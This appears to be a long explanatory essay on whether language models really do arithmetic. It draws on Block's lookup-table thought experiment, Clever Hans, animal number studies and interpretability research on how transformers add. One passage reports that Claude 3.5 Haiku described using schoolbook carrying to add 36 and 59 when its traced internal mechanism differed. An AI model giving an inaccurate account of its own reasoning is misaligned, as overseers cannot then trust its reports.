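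Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second party's replies make sense, and record them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It will answer sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

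The obvious objection is that the machine would be too big to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

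That reply works against a definition, but sensible answers can still be good evidence, because a tester who faces a real machine can rule out mechanisms that nobody could build. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test by arguing that no memorising machine could pass it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about the rulebook in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A finite book that can answer any sum must contain a method, because a table of all sums would never end.

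### How large a table of sums would be

Real tests use numbers of limited length, so a finite table could in principle pass them. For twenty-digit numbers we can work out its size:

- There are 9 × 10¹⁹ whole numbers with exactly twenty digits.
- They form 8.1 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs, or about 4 × 10³⁹ if the table lists each pair only once, whichever number comes first.
- Each answer takes nearly 70 bits to store, so the answers alone need almost 3 × 10⁴¹ bits.

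A network with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table of every sum of two twenty-digit numbers would be more than 10²⁸ times too big for it. Training could not have supplied the entries either. If a network had memorised a hundred trillion of these sums, the chance of a random one being among them would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. So even one right answer to a random twenty-digit sum is overwhelming evidence that the network did not look up the whole sum. The sum has to be random because a model may well have memorised the questions in a published test.

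Simplicity is more useful for the practical question of whether a system uses a method or a table than for telling addition from quus. Choi measures a system by the length of its description and notes that the shortest description of anything depends on the language used to write it. Addition and quus differ by one short condition, so an odd enough language could make quus the shorter of the two. The column method fits on a page, while the table takes 10⁴¹ bits, and no ordinary programming language could make up that difference.

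### Partial rules

Size does not rule out a mixture of small tables and partial rules. Block suggested that a smaller machine might converse roughly as well as most people if it combined a modest set of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He was thinking of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question.

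Suppose a system adds two twenty-digit numbers by cutting each into ten two-digit blocks. It looks up the sum of each pair of corresponding blocks in a 10,000-entry table, and adds 1 if the pair immediately to the right totals 100 or more. The method fails only when a pair totals exactly 99 and also receives a carry. In 274,958 + 315,067, for example, the last pair is 58 + 67 = 125, which sends a carry to the middle pair, 49 + 50 = 99. That pair now makes 100 and should pass on a carry, but the system checks only the total before the carry, so it answers 580,025 instead of 590,025.

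On random twenty-digit sums, this system would be right about 96% of the time. Its chance of a perfect score would be about 64% on a ten-question test and about 1% on a hundred-question test.

If a procedure fails on a fraction f of the tester's pool of sums, the chance that it answers n random questions from that pool correctly is (1 − f)ⁿ. After n right answers in a row, the tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ten thousand right answers would put it below 0.03%. That would rule out the block system, the pupil who drops carries and many other procedures, even if nobody had thought of them beforehand.

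A test result applies only to the kind of sum tested. Correct answers to ten thousand random twenty-digit sums don't guarantee correct answers for 21-digit numbers, or for a rare pattern of carries that random numbers almost never produce. Choi gives the example of an electronic circuit that adds any two numbers up to a fixed width without error, but needs more parts for every extra digit. Choi counts a system as knowing addition only if it has a mechanism of fixed size that can add numbers of any length, given enough working space. Tests within the circuit's width can't distinguish it from such a mechanism, and tests with longer numbers can rule out only circuits too narrow to add those numbers.

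A system can also look things up and still have the rule. If the block system checked for carries properly, it would add numbers of any length correctly while still using its table of 10,000 sums. Schoolchildren do much the same with the hundred single-digit sums they learn by heart.

Stored answers can't explain good summaries either, because there are too many possible texts, and some, such as a notice that the council wrote this morning, are new. But if the notice opens with its main point, that the bridge on Mill Road will close, a program could report this by copying the first sentence, without relating the closure to anything else in the notice. A tester could expose this shortcut with a notice that puts the main point last. Summaries can't be marked with a calculator, though, so their failure rate is harder to measure than that of sums.

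Correct answers alone cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same answer to every sum anyone could set. One might use the fact that ten ones make a ten, while the other relies on a collection of special cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from the steps the system shows or from inside the system.

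## What do trained animals show about performance without understanding?

Psychologists who study animals have long had to work out how a subject reaches its answers when it cannot explain them. Comparisons between language models and trained animals usually cite a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but did not. Later experiments with monkeys, chimpanzees and bees gave less clear results.

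### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child, with numerals to read and balls to count. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and by 1904 he appeared to add, work with fractions, read German and name the day of the week for a given date. That year, a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none.

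In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse could answer when nobody else present knew the answer. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated each test knowing the total.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not know |
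|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Many of the wrong answers were far off. When the card showed a 4, Hans tapped 8, and when it showed a 10, he tapped 17. He got 4 of 14 calendar dates right, but Pfungst learned that the horse's keeper had been standing by and knew the days for those four.

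Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people because Hans might have peered round the edge in many of them. Von Osten counted those doubtful cases as tests without sight, which put Hans's score without sight at about half. In the earlier tests where Hans clearly could not see the questioner, he was right 24% of the time.

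Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and about a third of a second later Hans stopped. Other people who got good answers from Hans made the same movements, and neither they nor von Osten meant to.

To confirm this, Pfungst made Hans give wrong answers. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 + 4 and kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst's book reports 26 such tests with similar results, although some critics have claimed that he never managed this check. The signal also explained why Hans had seemed to catch his own mistakes. If the questioner's head moved a little late, Hans would begin another tap and pull his hoof back before it landed.

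Hans had learned to tap while a questioner leaned forward and to stop when the questioner's head went up. As long as his teacher knew the answers, following this rule earned him the same rewards as doing arithmetic would have. A pupil who leaves out the carries still does part of the sum, but Hans left all of it to the questioner and read the result from his posture.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. He tested this by covering the horse's ears or holding a placard in front of his own mouth. Hans failed 19 times out of 20 when von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and was right all 28 times when von Osten believed it could get through. Pfungst repeated these tests and got some correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked, which astonished von Osten. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had produced his results.

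### Monkeys that add rewards

A monkey working at a touchscreen can't take cues from a questioner's posture. In *Symbol addition by monkeys provides evidence for normalized quantity coding* (2014), Livingstone, Pettine and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys 26 symbols that stood for 0 to 25 drops of a drink. The digits 0 to 9 had their usual values, and sixteen letters stood for 10 to 25. Each monkey chose between two symbols and received the number of drops its choice stood for. The monkeys usually chose the larger amount but had trouble with close values. According to the magazine Vice, they picked 8 over 7 only about 60% of the time.

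The researchers then put two symbols on one side and a single symbol on the other. A monkey that chose the pair received the total reward for both symbols. HuffPost's *Monkeys' Amazing Math Ability Casts Doubt On 'Processing' Theory* (2014) reports that within four months the three monkeys learned to choose well.

The monkeys might have memorised the total for each pair, since twenty-six symbols form only 351 pairs and they did hundreds of trials a day. So the researchers taught them a new set of symbols, made of filled squares in a three-by-three grid. The monkeys could add these too, including in combinations they had never seen. This is good evidence that they were combining two values rather than recalling a memorised total.

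They did not combine the values correctly, though. Their choices fit a simple formula:

value of a pair = larger number + w × smaller number

If w is 1, this is addition. If w is 0, the monkey ignores the smaller number. The monkeys fell between these extremes. Vice reports that they counted a 9 in full when it was the larger number of a pair but at about a third of its value when it was the smaller. If they had counted the 6 in 8 + 6 at a third, they would have valued the pair at 10 and preferred a single 11, 12 or 13, even though the pair's actual reward was 14. They did sometimes choose 13 over 8 + 6. With practice, they gave the smaller number closer to its full weight, even with the new symbols.

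These errors help to rule out other explanations. A monkey that preferred two symbols to one would overvalue pairs, but these monkeys undervalued them. They also hadn't learned a wrong value for 8, because they counted it in full when it was paired with a smaller number and discounted it when it was paired with a larger one. This pattern is also evidence against a well-known theory that the brain always compresses large numbers by a fixed amount.

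The monkeys' ability was real but narrow, because they only had to choose the larger amount, never produce a total. Their symbols had no place value, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monkey could learn to carry. According to *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* (*Semantic Associations*), a study of how monkeys link signs to quantities, a number sense that works without words cannot calculate exactly.

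People have this rough number sense too. In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students*, both groups added sets of objects without using words, and their accuracy depended on the ratio between the two amounts they had to choose between. The students could presumably also add exactly on paper. One person can therefore have both a rough method and an exact one, and errors from the rough method don't show that the exact one is missing.

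*Maze runners* (Haseltine and Beran, 2024) describes an experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson in which a chimpanzee, Sheba, looked at two numerals in different places, then came back and picked the numeral for their total. Haseltine and Beran don't consider this formal arithmetic, but they think it is probably related to it.

### When an animal's drives get in the way

Haseltine and Beran's experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret an animal's failures. Four rhesus monkeys used a joystick to steer a cursor into one of two arms of a maze on a screen. For each numeral the cursor touched, the monkey received that number of food pellets. All four monkeys did well when each arm held two numerals, as in 3 + 4 against 4 + 1. But they sometimes chose a single large numeral over a pair with a higher total, such as 5 over 3 + 3.

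A monkey that picks a 5 over a pair of 3s may be unable to add the 3s, or it may be unable to resist the 5. Haseltine and Beran favour the second explanation, which would make the failure one of performance, not competence. A later experiment by Boysen and Berntson supports this kind of explanation. Chimpanzees had to point to the smaller of two piles of sweets to receive the larger one, but they kept pointing to the larger pile and getting the smaller. They did much better when numerals replaced the sweets, so they could follow the rule when there was no food in front of them.

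Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with the psychologist B. F. Skinner and trained animals commercially, described more cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a box for food. It learned to do this with one coin, though it was somewhat reluctant to let go. With two, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without releasing them, much as raccoons handle food. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them on the way and root at them with their snouts. The pigs got slower over weeks of training, although the delays meant they got less food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift".

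In these animals, the new behaviour brought less reward than the behaviour it replaced. Training therefore did not select whatever scored well, which is what critics of language models assume it does. The pigs had reliably carried coins for weeks, so nobody would conclude from the change that they had never learned to do it.

### Do honeybees add?

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, claim that bees can learn to add one and subtract one. A bee first saw a group of blue or yellow shapes. One colour meant add one and the other meant subtract one, and the bee then had to fly to the display with the right number. It got sugar water for a correct choice and a bitter quinine solution for a wrong one. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2019), the researchers said training took four to seven hours. The journalist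 Annie Sneed reported that the bees began at chance and reached about 80% correct. They also succeeded with a number that had not come up in training. In a follow-up paper, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, the researchers say they have not shown that bees can do anything more complex than adding or subtracting one.

Even this limited claim is disputed. The review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* recounts objections by Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer, who thought that the transfer tests were too easy and that the rewards might have biased the bees. They wanted addition and subtraction problems with the same answer, such as 2 + 1 and 4 − 1, to compare the two operations fairly. Howard's team replied that they had used thousands of different patterns and controlled for features such as density and total area.

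Controlling for everything is very difficult, because a display with more shapes usually has more of other visual features too. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) trained ten bees to choose the display with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer. The total black area was always the same, but displays with more shapes generally had more edge and more alternation between dark and light. The bees passed the usual test, choosing correctly 71% of the time on shapes they had not seen in training.

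The researchers then separated number from the other cues. When both displays had two shapes but one had more edge, about two-thirds of choices followed the edge and related cues. When a display of two shapes had more edge than a display of three, only 37% of choices followed the number. The researchers also built a model with nine artificial neurons that responded only to how dark and light alternated. It reproduced several results that other researchers had taken as signs of a number sense, including treating an empty display as less than one shape.

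This experiment used displays from an earlier study by Howard's team on "more", "fewer" and zero, so it weakens the claim about addition only indirectly. MaBouDi and colleagues say they are not claiming that all animals lack number sense. By contrast, *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* argues that bees can extract number from what they see.

Another possibility is that bees do track number, but in a very simple way. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, fed a simulated circuit the view that a bee gets as it flies past the shapes. Four neurons were enough to estimate how many there were. They suggest that the bee's flight path makes the task much easier, and that the bee may need no concept of "more" or "zero". But a circuit that responds to number is different from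 one that responds to edges, however few neurons either has. Whether bees can add one remains unsettled, and finding a simple mechanism would not by itself show that they can't.

### Children who can recite numbers

Young children also learn to perform a number skill before they understand it. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and point to one toy for each word. When asked how many toys there are, some just repeat the last word, which gives the right answer whether or not they know what it means.

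In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn used a stricter test, now known as the "give a number" task. The experimenter puts out a pile of toys and asks the child for four of them. Many children who can count well past four grab a handful. The task is harder to fake because the child has to start from the number word and make a set of that size, which is the reverse of what she has practised.

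Wynn found that children learn the first few numbers one at a time. At first, a child can hand over one toy when asked but grabs a handful for any other number. Months later she can manage two, and later three. Then she begins to count out the toys and stop at the number she was asked for, and she can hand over five or six without learning each number separately. Researchers take this jump as the sign that she understands that the last number counted gives the size of the set.

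The chimpanzee Ai, whom Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught to label groups of objects with numerals, does not seem to have made this jump. She needed long training for each new numeral. Haseltine and Beran describe such animals' grasp of numerals as somewhat "fuzzy" rather than exact.

In *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?* (2012), Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested 84 children who had passed the task. Many did not know which of two numbers within their counting range was larger, or that each number is one more than the number before it. A child can therefore grasp counting and still lack something that seems basic to addition.

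### How far the comparison with AI goes

Comparing a language model to a trained animal suggests different conclusions depending on the animal. Hans did no arithmetic, while Livingstone's monkeys, which also worked for rewards, combined quantities they had never seen together. Rewarding outward behaviour produced both results, so the comparison is not evidence for or against understanding in language models.

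The danger of hidden cues also applies to machines. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a program that recognised horses in photographs. It relied partly on a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures, and when the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the program labelled it a horse.

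Such cues are easy to keep out of arithmetic tests. A tester can pick two long numbers at random and work out the total only after the model has answered, as in Pfungst's tests where the questioner did not know the answer. A user who types "I make it 824, is that right?" gives the model the kind of help Hans relied on. Summarising is harder to test fairly, because a reader who already knows the source can fill in what a vague summary leaves out and then give the model credit for it.

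Von Osten wanted to believe that Hans understood arithmetic, and he never accepted Pfungst's findings and went on exhibiting the horse. Developers who have spent years on a model, and users who depend on one, may likewise be too quick to see understanding in a good answer. But sceptics can be too quick to dismiss it if they assume there must be a hidden cue and never look for it. Pfungst identified the cue and then used it to control the horse's answers. Someone who calls a model's arithmetic a trick should likewise be able to say what the trick is and predict which sums the model will get wrong.

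MaBouDi's bees needed about 41 choices to learn their task and Livingstone's monkeys needed months, whereas large language models train on trillions of tokens. With that much material, more shortcuts fail on some of the examples, but the model also has far more to memorise.

Models also learn from text, which no animal in these experiments did. Nobody could tell the monkeys that a pair of symbols earned the sum of their separate rewards, whereas a model's training text includes explanations of carrying. But the model may repeat these explanations without being able to use them, like a child who can recite the numbers but can't hand over four toys.

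Finally, animals come to their training with drives and senses that a language model lacks. Hunger, for example, cannot explain why a model gets a sum wrong. The nearest thing to instinctive drift may be the bias towards likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4, though that bias comes from training. A model also doesn't start with the rough sense of quantity that monkeys and people share. For the monkeys, an 8 meant eight drops of juice, and when they misjudged a pair they still had a rough idea of its size. A model that learns only from text has to get any sense of how big 8 is from how people write about it.

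MaBouDi and colleagues argue that researchers can only be sure how an animal solves a number task once they have found the mechanism in its brain. Finding it is very difficult in a living bee. If a language model's weights are available, researchers can read every number inside the network, change some of them and rerun the same sum.

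## What happens inside a language model when it adds two numbers?

The numbers inside a network are easy to read but hard to interpret. A language model does billions of multiplications to produce a single token, and none is labelled with its purpose. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. Its researchers have studied addition closely because they know the right answers and can predict what different methods would look like inside the network.

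### How researchers look inside

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and thousands of neurons, which then process the information at each position. A neuron is a single number that rises when its input matches some pattern. When it rises, it changes the input to later layers and the scores of particular tokens. For "226 − 68 =", the model needs the answer by the time it has processed the equals sign, because it predicts the next token from that position.

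A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one fact, such as the answer to the sum, from a network's internal activity. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). From layer 16 onwards, the probes could pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates with high accuracy, but only when they read the activity at the equals sign.

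A successful probe proves that the network contains the information, but the network may never use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's hand, though the hand doesn't use that information. A failed probe proves less, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

To find out what the network uses, researchers need a causal intervention. They change part of its internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Nikankin and colleagues used one kind, called patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's activity with its activity on an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =". If the model then became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part mattered. Researchers can also knock a part out by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many sums.

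If accuracy falls after a knock-out, the model needed that part for those sums, but we still don't know what the part does. Knocking out a part that only detects arithmetic in the text could lower accuracy as much as knocking out one that adds. Interventions are most convincing when researchers correctly predict the particular wrong answer that will result, as Pfungst did when he made Hans tap 20 by staying bent forward.

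### Small networks that add on a clock

The most complete account of a network's arithmetic comes from networks far smaller than any chatbot. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours instead of 12, so the answer to 100 + 20 was 7. There are only 12,769 such sums. In a typical version of the experiment, like the one in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), researchers train a network on about 3,830 of them and test it on the rest.

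At first, the network memorises its training sums and does badly on sums it hasn't seen. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums suddenly rises, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that after the jump, the network added numbers by rotation. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, which lands on 2 o'clock.

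The network has no dial to turn. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which fix a point on a circle, and it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 270 and 150 degrees, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. So the sum has these coordinates:

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

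sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

That is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

To give an answer, the network scores every hour on the clock. As *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) explains, an hour's score is the cosine of the angle between that hour and the point the network has reached. The right answer, 2 o'clock, is 0 degrees away and scores 1, while 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock are each 30 degrees away and score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose a wrong answer.

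The network deals with this by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second dial turns 150 degrees for every hour. On that dial, 1 and 3 o'clock are both 150 degrees from 2 o'clock and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original networks used three to eight speeds.

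Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by examining the weights and by removing particular speeds from the network's activity. They also found that the rotation method formed gradually while the network was still answering from memory, so the jump was less sudden than it looked. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised sums acted as noise that interfered with the rotation method, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only as training cleared them away. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to efficiency. Training of this kind usually penalises large weights, and the general method can get the same results with smaller ones.

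This is a counterexample to one premise of the critics' argument, that training settles on the first procedure it reaches. These networks memorised first and later replaced memorisation with a general method. But the conditions favoured the general method, because the task is tiny and exact and the penalty on large weights discourages memorising. Other training settings can produce other methods. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found an alternative to this "Clock" algorithm in some networks and nicknamed it the "Pizza".

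A later paper, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), argues that networks that learn to multiply on the same kind of clock do so by converting multiplication into addition. On a seven-hour clock, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3² giving 2 and 3³ giving 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is a full circle plus 5. These networks had seemed to use every possible dial speed at once, which suggested a less orderly algorithm, but the paper attributes this to analysing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition.

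### Partial rules in full language models

The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps round as if on a ten-hour clock, even though the sum as a whole doesn't. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. A language model might therefore use the same trick for part of a sum. But it learns addition as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about how orderly the resulting method is.

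Nikankin and colleagues argue that the way a language model adds two numbers is not very orderly. They studied four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the equals sign, and neurons in the later layers then raise the score of the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of that increase.

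Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds to any subtraction whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. None of them works out the whole answer, but each adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up the highest. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

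Rough rules can give an exact answer when enough of them are combined. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, and another favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three. A fourth rule, favouring answers from 140 to 165, leaves only 158.

Experiments that removed neurons supported this account. When the researchers removed every neuron that followed one rule, accuracy on the sums where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. The model still got most answers right, partly because other rules supported them. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons from several of the rules that applied to a sum.

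The sums the model got wrong had more rule-following neurons on average than the sums it got right, although the researchers had expected fewer rules to cover them. On the wrong sums, the neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost. This bears on whether the model uses a patchwork or a method, because a patchwork should fail where it has gaps, and these errors looked more like noise.

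Nikankin's team also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, using copies of the model that its developers had published from different stages. The rules built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the correct answers from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The team found no switch from one method to another like the one in the small networks.

### Numbers on a helix

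Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first looked at how the models represent numbers. Each model's representation of a number combined a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with four circular patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the helix that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 and 46 are at the same angle but different heights.

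To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each dial. For 36 + 59, this works as follows.

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Positions added | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, which wraps round to 0 | 0 |
| Every 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, which wraps round to 5 | 5 |
| Every 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The dial of 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial of 10, which makes it much easier to tell 95 from 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use dials for this reason, just as people prefer written digits to a slide rule when they need an exact answer.

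The researchers tested this in GPT-J by patching, replacing the activity for one of the numbers with a reconstruction made from only the nine values that describe a position on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer 86% as much as restoring the real activity did. A curve with the same number of values but no circular components raised it 37% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result doesn't just reflect how flexible the shape is.

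They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the output token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model represents 36 and 59 as helices and produces the helix for 95, but they couldn't isolate the step that adds them. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities from the small networks. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, which got 98% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

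### A circuit for each digit

When people add on paper, they work one column at a time. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 models also handle the digits separately, even though they receive "347" as a single token.

They looked for neurons that were sensitive to a single column. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the ones column. A neuron that responds the same way to all three, but differently when the ones digits change, probably helps work out the ones digit of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers belonged to one of the resulting circuits. That is far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin's team found sufficient, but many neurons can be sensitive to a digit without being needed for the answer.

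The researchers then had the model work on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity in its ones circuit with the activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. If that circuit controls only the ones digit, the answer should be 573, and in this example it was.

Across 200 pairs of additions, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the predicted mixture in 51% of swaps of the ones circuit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a swap changed the answer, it tended to change the intended digit. Random damage would hardly ever turn 578 into 573, so this is stronger evidence for a column-like structure than a fall in accuracy would be. But the low rates suggest that other parts of the model also help determine each digit.

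None of those sums involved a carry, so a model that always dropped carries would have got them right too. In a further test, the researchers put activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into the ones circuit. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The ones circuit had supplied the 2 but hadn't passed on the carry, and Baeumel and colleagues infer that something else in the model deals with carries. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of two-digit sums right, which it could not have done without handling carries. It seems to work out the digit and the carry separately, whereas someone adding on paper gets both from the same step.

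### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced one way that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, gets the tens right without carrying. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features activated which, then checked the results by changing activity in the real model.

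For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that run at the same time.

- **Size.** Some features respond to a number of roughly the right size. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Other features respond to a number that ends in exactly 9. They activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates one for a sum that ends in 5.

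The model then combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

In this simplified picture, the model needs no separate step to detect that 6 + 9 is more than ten, because the size estimate already covers both digits of each number. As long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is the right answer. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a pupil who forgot the carry would write.

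The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct, but it isn't the one they had traced. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums.

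The model may still be able to carry digits, and it may well follow the schoolbook method when it writes out a sum in steps. But its explanation of an answer it gave immediately is not good evidence of how it got that answer.

The model also used the feature for 6 + 9 in other contexts. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in journal references, including one where the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

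Nobody had asked the model to add anything in these texts, and a journal reference looks nothing like "36 + 59 =". A single piece of arithmetic that works in such different settings is close to what this debate means by a concept. The model can also use an intermediate result without writing it out. For (4 + 5) × 3, it calculated 9 internally and answered only 27.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, and even in the successful cases they could explain only a small part of what happens. The change from 1995 to 1998 is better evidence than the traced diagram because it came from intervening on the real model.

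### The same neurons for sums, stories and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested more systematically whether models use the same parts for different forms of a problem. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. The form can greatly affect accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right as code, 75% as bare arithmetic and 65% as word problems.

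For each form, the researchers ranked the neurons by how much they affected the answer. The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and the overlap shrank as less important neurons were included. Disabling the shared neurons made performance fall quickly, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept a few hundred shared neurons per layer and set the other late-layer neurons to their average values, the model added and subtracted almost as well as before.

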